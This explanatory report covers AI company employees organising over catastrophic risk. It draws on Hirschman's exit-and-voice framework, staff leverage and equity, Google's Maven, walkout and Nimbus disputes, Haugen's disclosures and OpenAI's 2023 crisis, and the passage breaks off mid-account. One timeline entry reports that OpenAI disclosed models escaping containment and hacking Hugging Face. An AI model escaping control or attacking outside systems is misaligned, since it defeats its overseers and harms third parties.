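# Why AI Company Employees Organise Over Catastrophic Risk, and What They Have Done

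## Who can act inside an AI company, and what forms action takes

In employee activism over catastrophic AI risk, people who work at AI companies try to change what those companies build, or how fast, because they think the technology could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The companies are the frontier AI companies, or labs, that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm; and Meta, which owns Facebook. People at these companies have long argued about the risks, mostly in private, but much more of the argument became public in 2026. A New York Times report that The Irish Times carried as *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), based on talks with a dozen employees, described AI workers organising in office messaging channels, in encrypted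 chats and at private dinners.

### The people involved

Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and work on ways of keeping them under control, so they are often the first to see evidence of danger. Other researchers try to make models more capable, and engineers build the software and run the computing clusters that training depends on. Executives decide what to train and when to release it. A company could probably go on training models for some time without its safety researchers, but it would have more trouble doing without the people who run the training.

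Few employees have any formal say in these decisions. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and a separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close analysis of the company's stock market filing, describes one small exception, a special class of employee shares that carry votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. On thezvi's reading, founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. For most purposes, though, staff have to persuade or pressure the people who decide.

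### How this concern differs from other workplace disputes

Catastrophic risk is harder to turn into a workplace demand than pay, discrimination or military contracts. In a dispute over pay or discrimination, the employee is the injured party and the employer can fix the problem on its own. Employees who object to a military contract are concerned about other people's lives, but management can still meet their demand by cancelling the contract. A catastrophe would harm everyone, but it has not happened yet and its likelihood has to be forecast. One company's restraint might also achieve little if its rivals carried on. Executives cite competition from Chinese developers, and people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause.

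Unusually, the employer often accepts that AI could be catastrophic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could do grievous harm to the world. An executive can therefore agree with a worried researcher about nearly everything without changing what the company does. Disputes inside a lab are usually about how large the danger is, how soon it might arrive, and whether slowing down at that company would help.

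Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that despite this shared premise, people kept quiet in public for years because they feared looking alarmist or extreme. Leahy has a cause to promote, but the private chats in the same report fit his account.

### Exit and voice

The standard terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. A person who thinks an organisation is going wrong can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Customers switch brands or complain, and employees resign or object.

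Exit and voice affect each other. A credible threat to leave strengthens voice if managers would mind the loss and have time to respond before it happens. Actual departure can weaken voice. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railway, which went on performing badly even though shippers could use trucks. The customers most annoyed by the railway switched to trucks, which left it with the ones least likely to complain. A lab could end up in a similar position if its most worried researchers all resign. Loyalty matters in the theory because it delays exit, and so gives people a reason to try voice first.

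Hirschman originally treated leaving as generally requiring no sacrifice, loyalty aside, and speaking up as taking time, effort and money. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), he revised his view of speaking up, arguing that under some conditions the effort becomes a benefit because people value taking part for its own sake. For AI staff, the assumption about leaving also needs revising, since leaving a frontier lab can cost a person millions of dollars, for reasons given in the section on leverage below.

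### Forms of action

The table lists forms of action from least to most exposed. The order is approximate because, for example, a formal whistleblower may stay unknown to the public but take a much larger legal risk than someone who signs an open letter.

| Form | What it risks | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat | Little, unless a participant leaks it or the company inspects its own messaging system | Trusted colleagues, sometimes at rival companies |
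| Internal petition | Managers know who signed; a reputation for being difficult | Executives and other staff |
| Anonymous talk to the press | Dismissal or a legal claim if the company traces the leak | The public and lawmakers, who cannot judge the speaker's standing |
| Signed open letter | A permanent public record, though many signatories share the exposure | The public, management and staff at other companies |
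| Public post while employed | Discipline or sidelining that falls on one named person | The public, with the added weight of a serving insider |
| Public resignation | Salary, unearned shares, access to inside information, perhaps later jobs in the field | The press, lawmakers and former colleagues |
| Formal whistleblowing | Retaliation, legal costs and a long wait; the law protects only some disclosures | Regulators, legislators or a company's board |
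| Standing organisation | Organisers stay identifiable for as long as it lasts | Staff across companies, and management as a bargaining partner |
| Strike | Pay, and the job itself where the law does not protect the stoppage | Management directly, because work stops |

A public resignation is both exit and voice, since it ends a person's influence in internal meetings and gives them an audience outside. Forms of action that involve less personal sacrifice also make those that involve more easier to take. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026, a colleague wrote internally that "Jacob took the group chat public". Seven months earlier, Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI with public statements, as Entrepreneur recounted in *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher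 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the new development in Coxon's case was that key people still employed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning. Those employees moved several rows down the table without quitting.

### Sources of leverage

Employees' leverage comes mainly from how few people can do the most important work. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 华尔街见闻 report on the Chinese hiring market, cites a headhunter's estimate that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The headhunter profits from scarcity, but the reasoning behind the estimate is sound enough. A single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, so someone who has already made the expensive mistakes elsewhere is very valuable. Much of what these people know is not written down, so a company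 loses it when they leave.

There is good evidence that these companies improve pay when staff might leave. In 2025 Meta offered researchers at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, some worth millions, and later dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months for their first shares, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. But a company can raise pay on its own, and doing so helps it compete. Slowing down makes it less competitive, so success in pay negotiations is weak evidence that staff could win a slowdown.

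Scarcity also protects far fewer people than the headlines suggest. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮, 2026) reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. A company that can absorb that much turnover is unlikely to change course because one more person leaves. The paper also argues that employers set top salaries by estimating how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. On this view, the premium is for whichever skill is currently the bottleneck, and it will disappear when another skill becomes the bottleneck, even if the person stays.

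This is awkward for anyone worried about a race between labs, because the departure a company fears most is a move to a competitor, which takes expertise to another participant in the race. Anthropic, another frontier lab, began this way. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, left OpenAI with six colleagues over disagreements about safety and founded the company in February 2021 (Observer, *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom*, 2025).

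Automation may weaken staff leverage further. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* cites figures from the filing showing that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. For now, this might make each engineer's departure a greater loss to the company, which also takes in $6.6 million of revenue a year per employee. If AI systems come to do most of the research as well, researchers will have much less leverage from threatening to leave, which is an argument for using it soon.

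### Pay, equity and other restraints

Pay at the frontier labs is very high, even for the technology industry. OpenAI's 110 employees in Britain received an average of about $3.1 million each in 2025, around two thirds in shares, up from about $1.47 million in 2024, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). The largest packages go to researchers on the most advanced models, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular employee earns. At Anthropic, base salaries for staff software engineers run from $350,000 to $850,000 before shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*.

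Money on this scale can make resignation easier, since someone with a few million dollars in the bank does not need the next pay cheque. Equity, meaning company shares or rights to shares, can make it harder, because employees earn, or "vest", their grant gradually as they serve. For example, a researcher who receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years forfeits $3 million by resigning after one year.

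Most of Anthropic's stock units take four years of service to earn, and they carried a second condition tied to the company's stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. 宁明亮 gives the median tenure of an Anthropic researcher as 0.8 years. On an even four-year schedule, a researcher with that tenure would have earned a fifth of their first grant and would lose the rest by leaving. The short tenure probably reflects fast hiring more than people quitting, since the workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The same article puts the paper value of all outstanding stock options at $98.2 billion in June 2026. About $50.1 billion of that had vested, and the remaining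 $48 billion or so still depended on conditions such as continued service.

Even vested shares can be hard to turn into cash, because employees of a private company mostly have to wait for it to arrange a sale. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that a 2025 Anthropic buyback let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a cap of $2 million per person. OpenAI is also still private, and Altman said in September 2026 that it would not list that year, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*.

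Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Most other restrictions on selling end within 180 days, by mid-May 2027. After that, vested shares will do much less to deter employees from acting. Unvested shares will still tie them to the company, and a public warning that lowers the share price will now cost their colleagues money too. Amodei has reportedly worried about how large sums affect staff commitment. Anthropic is said to ask job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero.

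Money is not the only reason employees stay. A 2025 study by the investment firm SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. TechRepublic, in *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, adds that younger researchers often choose based on mission when competing offers are close. This is loyalty in Hirschman's sense, which can lead employees to object loudly because they care about the company, but can also lead them to believe that staying is the safest choice for the world.

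Employees are also bound by confidentiality duties, which cover unreleased models and internal test results and usually outlast the job. A researcher can therefore warn publicly of serious danger but cannot show the evidence, which makes the warning easy to dismiss. Some companies have also used non-disparagement agreements, in which departing employees promise not to criticise them. US labour law protects some joint action over working conditions, and whistleblower statutes protect some reports of wrongdoing, but legislators wrote neither to address the risk of human extinction.

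Signing a letter can be riskier for a foreign employee than for a citizen, because losing the job can also mean having to leave the country. A researcher on an H-1B, the common US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave.

### Timeline of the main cases

- **April 2018:** Google employees' letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-imagery contract, becomes public.
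- **November 2018:** Google employees walk out over the company's handling of sexual harassment.
- **December 2020:** The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru leaves Google in a dispute over a research paper.
- **February 2021:** Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- **October 2021:** Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, goes public as a whistleblower.
- **November 2023:** Most of OpenAI's staff threaten to leave after the board dismisses Altman.
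- **May 2024:** Journalists reveal the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements.
- **June 2024:** Current and former AI company employees publish the Right to Warn letter.
- **2024 to 2026:** AI company staff write letters and mount a union drive over military uses of AI.
- **February 2026:** Sharma resigns from Anthropic and Hitzig from OpenAI.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that some of its models escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.
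- **July 2026:** The Pacing the Frontier statement appears.
- **8 September 2026:** Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic; Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, date the post to 9 September.
- **10 September 2026:** Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announces the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower improvement of AI capabilities.
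- **October 2026:** OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading.

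## Employee campaigns and whistleblowing at Google and Facebook, 2018 to 2024

Technology workers had been challenging their employers for years before AI staff began to organise over catastrophic risk. Most of the well-documented campaigns took place at Google. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against a military contract and the company's handling of sexual harassment, and won concessions on both. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of staff after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. By contrast, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, acted alone when she gave internal documents to regulators, journalists and politicians.

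### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence quickly. According to the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), its first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. Software would detect and classify objects in the footage and alert human analysts. If this went well, the Pentagon planned to use similar technology in other intelligence work. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google quietly won an 18-month contract in September 2017 through another contractor, ECS Federal.

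An organiser given the pseudonym Kim described the campaign inside Google in detail to Ben Tarnoff, a technology worker and writer. Kim was hardly neutral, but the account helps explain how the protest spread. Employees from several teams first took their objections to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed them. The group then described the project on Google's internal social network. Colleagues reacted so strongly that the group helped write an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive.

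About 100 people signed on the first night and more than 1,000 within a day. At a company-wide meeting that day, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid this sort of work asked what voice staff had beyond a question-and-answer session. As Kim remembered it, Google co-founder Sergey Brin answered that asking the question was the voice she had, and that very few companies would allow it. Kim said almost everyone who heard this found it out of touch, and about 1,500 more people signed over two days. Volunteers in offices around the world then started small projects. One group kept a list of people who had resigned over Maven, and another submitted questions about Maven to every company-wide meeting and got colleagues to vote them up.

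The signatories demanded that Google cancel the project immediately, and that it adopt and enforce a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. In the letter, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprinted in full, they also argued that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

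Sources differ on how many employees signed or resigned. Global News reported about 3,000 signatures in early April, and Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 in May. The introduction to Tarnoff's interview with Kim gives nearly 5,000 signatures and dozens of resignations, while Gizmodo reported about a dozen resignations. The lower figures are probably safer, because Gizmodo's reporters talked to several of the people who were leaving, while the introduction openly supports the campaign.

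Greene tried to reassure people by saying that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons, and that the contract was worth only $9 million. Google also held three two-hour meetings on Maven, open to any employee. But on 31 May The Intercept (2018) published internal emails in which Google's business development staff expected revenue from the work to rise from $15 million to $250 million a year. The next day Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract. Google had probably been preparing the decision for longer than a day, so the emails are unlikely to have been the only cause. More than 700 academics had signed a letter of support by then. Kim thought that losing people's trust had hurt executives as much as anything the organisers did.

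Few people expected the decision, and management had appeared indifferent even when the campaign was close to winning. Gizmodo had written in May that the pressure seemed to have done little to sway Google, and Kim said that some organisers were losing heart.

Google met the demands only in part. It kept working on Maven until March 2019, and it did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts. In June 2018 it published AI principles in which it pledged not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms, but said it would continue to work with the military in many other areas. The pledge was much narrower than a ban on warfare technology, and might not have ruled out Maven, which Google had always described as a tool for flagging images for human review. Google went somewhat further that October,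 when it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

The Pentagon's project continued without Google's engineers. In early 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's standard cloud service. The campaign had changed what Google would build much more than it changed what the Pentagon got. Anyone who hopes to slow AI development by persuading a single company faces the same problem, because other companies can continue the work.

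Google removed the weapons pledge from its public principles in February 2025, almost seven years after making it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). A spokesperson answered questions by pointing to a company blog post, *Responsible AI*, which does not mention the removal. In the post, Google refers to global competition for AI leadership and argues that democracies should lead in AI development. Because the pledge was company policy and no contract bound Google to it, the company could drop it without anyone else's consent.

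### The November 2018 walkout

In late October 2018 the New York Times reported on years of sexual harassment allegations at Google and multimillion-dollar payouts to executives accused of misconduct. Engadget's *Google Walkout protest included 20,000 participants Friday* (2018) quotes the walkout organiser Meredith Whittaker as saying that one of those executives, Andy Rubin, received $90 million. Rubin denied the allegations. Employees began planning a protest on an internal forum, and by the following Monday more than 200 intended to take part (Fortune, 2018). On 1 November, by the organisers' count, 20,000 workers walked out of 50 offices around the world.

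The organisers wanted Google to end forced arbitration, which makes employees take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They also demanded a commitment to end pay inequality, a public report on sexual harassment and a better process for reporting misconduct. They called for an employee representative on the board (CNN, 2018) and for the chief diversity officer to answer directly to Pichai. In *We’re the Organizers of the Google Walkout. Here Are Our Demands* (Portside), they pointed out that Google had always told its employees they were owners.

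Pichai apologised a week later in Google's *A note to our employees* and made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault. The accompanying plan, *Our commitments and actions* (2018), promised staff figures on how many harassment complaints the company had upheld. D'Onfro (2018), in *Read Google CEO's response to employee sexual harassment protests*, reported that Google refused the board seat. This left the company's decision-making as it was. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, credits the walkout with contributing to a larger change, the end of forced arbitration for full-time staff.

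### Retaliation claims and the Alphabet Workers Union

By spring 2019 the walkout's organisers were accusing Google of punishing them. Employees called for a day of action on 1 May (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Employees Call for 'May 1 Day of Action'*). They wanted the company to reverse the alleged retaliation and let an outside party investigate how it handled complaints. Google replied that it prohibits retaliation, The Verge reported. Most of the known organisers have since left Google, which is consistent with their account, but people leave technology companies for many other reasons.

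Better evidence came from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces labour law in private companies. Five people whom Google had fired after they led protests against company policies petitioned the agency, which investigated for a year, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In December 2020 it issued a complaint alleging that Google had illegally fired two employees, monitored staff who viewed a presentation about forming a union, and interrogated others, according to Bond's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*. Google said the employees had seriously violated its policies. In May 2021 the agency's acting head lawyer moved to add three more dismissed workers to the case, according to Tech Newsday's *Google ‘arguably violated’ Law By Firing Workers, Says NLRB* (2021). An NLRB complaint is an accusation that the agency's lawyers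 still have to prove, but it carries more weight than the organisers' word alone because it follows an investigation.

Some employees had already concluded that they needed a permanent organisation. In August 2018, news broke of Project Dragonfly, Google's secret plan for a censored search engine in China, and staff wrote another open letter. Two anonymous employees who circulated it argued that workers could not keep fighting one project at a time, which they called "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" (quoted in Belfield). Some of the Maven organisers were also talking about a union by then.

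The Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company, went public in January 2021 with a few hundred members and the backing of an established union, the Communications Workers of America. It is a minority union, so workers can join without the union first winning a majority vote. Google therefore has no legal duty to bargain with it on behalf of the workforce. But the union can admit anyone who works for Alphabet in the United States, including the temporary staff and contractors who make up about half of Google's workers. It can also campaign on ethical questions that would rarely appear in a pay agreement. The union gave organisers a structure that could outlast a single dispute, but no formal say over which contracts Google signed.

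### The Project Nimbus dismissals

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Workers at both companies objected in an anonymous letter in October 2021, and the letter grew into a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid. They argued that Israel was likely to use the technology for violence because there was so little oversight. After the war in Gaza began, they said this was happening, which Google denied.

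Google had ended its part in Maven by letting a contract run out, but the Nimbus contract, which it signed before the protests started, left it less room to do the same. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how organisations resist pressure over their AI systems, reports that the contract contained terms to keep the service running and shield it from outside pressure. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, treats clauses of this kind as a corporate response to worker activism. That may be only part of the explanation, because the Israeli government had its own reasons to want a guaranteed service.

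In April 2024 protesters occupied Google's New York offices and the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, in Sunnyvale, California. Three participants wrote in The Nation (2024) that the action was an escalation after years of asking Google to cancel the contract. Google kept the contract. It fired 28 people for disrupting work and then about 20 more, according to Daily Sabah. The workers filed a complaint with the NLRB, alleging that Google had punished people for "participation (or perceived participation)" in a peaceful protest, according to Claims Journal's *Fired Google Workers Ousted Over Israeli Contract Protests File Complaint* (2024). The workers filed this complaint themselves, before any investigation, unlike the complaint of 2020.

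One dismissed engineer told National Review that the law protected the protest because the software employees have to build is one of their working conditions. AI staff who stop work over what a model might do to the rest of the world would need a similar argument.

### Frances Haugen's disclosures

Haugen worked on a Facebook team that tried to limit misinformation around elections. The company disbanded the team after the US election of November 2020, and the riot at the Capitol two months later added to her worries, according to a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. She decided to expose how much Facebook knew about the harm it was causing. A lawyer at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid helped her plan the documents' release and obtain whistleblower protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.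 A public relations firm joined later.

The SEC protects people who report possible breaches of securities law, which is mainly concerned with whether companies deceive investors. Haugen was worried about hatred, misinformation and violence, so her complaints to the SEC had to present these as matters on which Facebook had misled its shareholders. According to Just Security, she filed eight complaints, and the SEC may pass such information to the Department of Justice and state attorneys general.

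As well as going to the SEC, Frances Haugen gave an interview to the CBS programme 60 Minutes and testified to the Senate in October 2021. In the interview (CBS News, *Whistleblower*), she said that Facebook's own research showed that angry and divisive content kept people on the platform, and that the company switched off many of its election safety measures after the vote. Fortune (2021) reported that five state attorneys general had received some of the documents, that American and European news organisations had redacted copies, and that she had spoken to lawmakers in France and Britain.

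The documents made it hard for Facebook to dismiss her as a disgruntled former employee, though it could still dispute her reading of them. Most AI researchers who have warned about catastrophic risk could show much less because they were bound by confidentiality.

Her disclosures gave outsiders new information, and some decisions followed. Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children in September 2021, after the first newspaper stories based on her documents. In October 2023 dozens of states, including the five that had received documents from her, sued the company, by then called Meta, over harm to young users. The states had also investigated the company themselves, so it is hard to measure how much her disclosures contributed to the lawsuit.

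The securities complaints looked less promising. In October 2021, the SEC would not say whether it had opened an investigation. Kang (2021) explained in *Will the SEC Add to Facebook's Woes?* that to win a case, the SEC would have had to prove that executives meant to hide problems or lie about them. Popovich (2022) reported in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC* that Haugen filed two more complaints in February 2022. Her actions did not give Facebook's remaining employees more influence over how the platform worked.

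### How the cases compare

| Case | Target and demand | Cost to participants | Result and how long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | A Pentagon contract; cancel it and ban warfare technology | About a dozen people resigned | Google did not renew; a narrower weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| Walkout, 2018 | Handling of harassment; end forced arbitration, add an employee to the board | Organisers alleged retaliation, which Google denied | Google changed its arbitration rules and refused the board seat |
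| Alphabet Workers Union, 2021 | Pay, conditions and ethics across the company | Dues and visibility to management | A lasting organisation without company-wide bargaining rights |
| Project Nimbus, 2021 to 2024 | An Israeli government contract; cancel it | About 50 people lost their jobs or went on leave, by the workers' count | Google kept the contract |
| Haugen, 2021 | Facebook's conduct and public statements; outside scrutiny | One person took on the legal risk and the publicity | Documents that Facebook could not take back; legal consequences uncertain |

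The results of these campaigns seem to have depended less on how much employees sacrificed than on whether management could grant the demand on its own without giving up much. Most signatories of the Maven letter lost nothing, and it produced the broadest change in company policy, while the Nimbus protesters lost their jobs and got no concession. Google could let a small contract lapse, even one that it hoped would grow, and it could rewrite its arbitration rules. An employee on the board would have taken some control away from executives, and they refused that even when 20,000 people walked out. A demand to slow down frontier AI is closer to the demand for a board seat than to the Maven demand, because it affects the company's main business.

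Haugen's result lasted for a different reason. Facebook could not make the documents secret again, even if it reversed any policies it had changed in response to her.

### Whether Google became less tolerant of dissent

Abdalla argues that technology companies retaliated more in response to the activism of the late 2010s, and that workers now win less often. Events at Google seem to support this. In 2018 the company hosted debates on Maven with speakers from both sides, and the employees who left over the project did so voluntarily. By the end of 2020 it faced federal allegations of illegal firings and surveillance, and in 2024 it dismissed dozens of people within weeks. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social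 network. The Maven campaign had taken off with a post on an internal network of that kind.

The protests had also changed. Occupying an executive's office is far more disruptive than signing a letter, and Google might well have fired people for it in 2018. But workers alleged that Google also dismissed people who had taken no part in the occupations. If it did, the change in tactics explains less of the company's response. A 2026 letter against a new Pentagon deal, signed by close to 600 employees, is a fairer comparison with the Maven letter. According to the Fortune reporter, executives told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military and went ahead, which is more a refusal to listen than a punishment.

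Abdalla also counted worker actions at Google and Microsoft reported in American newspapers and found 153, including petitions, leaks and lawsuits. They peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Fear of retaliation could explain the decline, but so could editors losing interest, as Abdalla acknowledges. The count also combines disputes over pay and discrimination with disputes over what the companies build.

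Google probably became less tolerant of organising, and most of the change seems to have come in 2019, soon after the successful protests. There is only weak evidence that it became less tolerant of petitions, but it did become less willing to act on them. Laura Nolan told a Fortune reporter that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position, and a Google DeepMind researcher told the same reporter that automation was making internal resistance harder. In 2020, Belfield expected the shortage of AI talent to keep giving workers bargaining power. That forecast has held up well for top researchers' pay, but much less well for their influence over military contracts.

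## Mass departures and a mass threat to leave OpenAI, 2020 to 2023

Google's employees mostly tried to change their company from the inside, while OpenAI's staff twice left or threatened to leave as a group. About a dozen people left in late 2020 and early 2021, which led to the founding of Anthropic. In November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

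### The departures that founded Anthropic

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. According to the announcement, he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research than on products. Altman said he looked forward to working with the new group, and Amodei told colleagues they all shared the same goal.

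The handful who left turned out to be a fairly large group. In an online discussion, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, readers used social media to work out who had gone. Jack Clark and Chris Olah announced that they were leaving too, and one reader reported that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had left. LinkedIn profiles suggest that Amodei's sister Daniela left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. This roughly matches a later account by the Wall Street Journal reporters Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, which says the Amodeis left with nearly a dozen others.

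Amodei has explained the decision to leave somewhat differently over time. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, he denied that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or over selling products, noting that he had helped commercialise GPT-3. He said he wanted to develop powerful AI more cautiously and honestly, and thought arguing with someone else's vision was a waste of time. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, he said OpenAI's leaders had not seemed serious enough about building the technology properly. In the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from June 2026, he said that disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave, and that the deciding problem was dishonesty. These explanations are compatible, but he became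 blunter about OpenAI's leaders as the two companies became fiercer rivals.

Hagey and Jin, who interviewed current and former employees of both companies, found that the founders also left over power and credit. Amodei felt that Altman played down his contributions, and he fought to keep Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, off the language model project. In 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. When Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

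Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist when these demands were made, testified in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (October 2025) that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said he did not know the exact conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and Altman should have refused them outright.

Talk of leaving had probably changed OpenAI's plans once before. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people, to governments, including those of Russia and China. Amodei considered quitting, several other employees talked about quitting, and the company dropped the idea. Page Hedley, its policy adviser at the time, thought Altman had worried more about losing staff than about the risk of war. OpenAI says the idea never got beyond high-level brainstorming.

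### Whether the exit made AI safer

Amodei defends leaving by arguing that a successful rival can change a company more than a dissenting employee can. He says that if Anthropic adopts good practices and still attracts customers and researchers, other companies will copy those practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". His main example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires it to tighten security and limits on use as its models become more dangerous. Other companies published similar policies within months. He also said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, partly to avoid setting off a race.

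Anthropic's founders also argued that useful safety research requires the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders, told Vox in 2023 that the shortage of experiments on such models was badly holding back the field. Safety researchers who build their own frontier models do not have to ask another company for access.

The argument against leaving is that the founders used the skills that had produced GPT-3 to create another competitor. Vox reported that Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion by mid-2023, and that its leaked pitch to investors described models that could "begin to automate large portions of the economy". It needed revenue to pay for them. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei admitted in February 2026 that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure. The exit also removed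 people from OpenAI who might have objected to its later decisions, as in Hirschman's railway example, although Sutskever and others with similar worries were still there.

Anthropic's effect on the AI race depends largely on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without it. ChatGPT appeared before Anthropic had released a product, so the race would almost certainly have started anyway. But in the June 2026 interview Amodei described his company as "very far ahead" on model quality, and at that point Anthropic was helping to set the pace its rivals had to match. Anthropic has also influenced its rivals' written safety policies, but publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model. There is now a stronger case that Anthropic has added to the competition than that it has made other companies more careful.

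### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board, unusually, ran a non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to make sure that AGI benefited humanity, even at the expense of investors. Its six members in November 2023 were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Helen Toner, an AI policy expert; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

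On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the independent directors fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Publicly, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, in a message that The Pragmatic Engineer reproduced. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the decision moments before it became public.

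On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had fired Altman over a breakdown in communication with him, not over malfeasance or the company's financial, safety or security practices, according to Fortune (2023). Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new company to investors.

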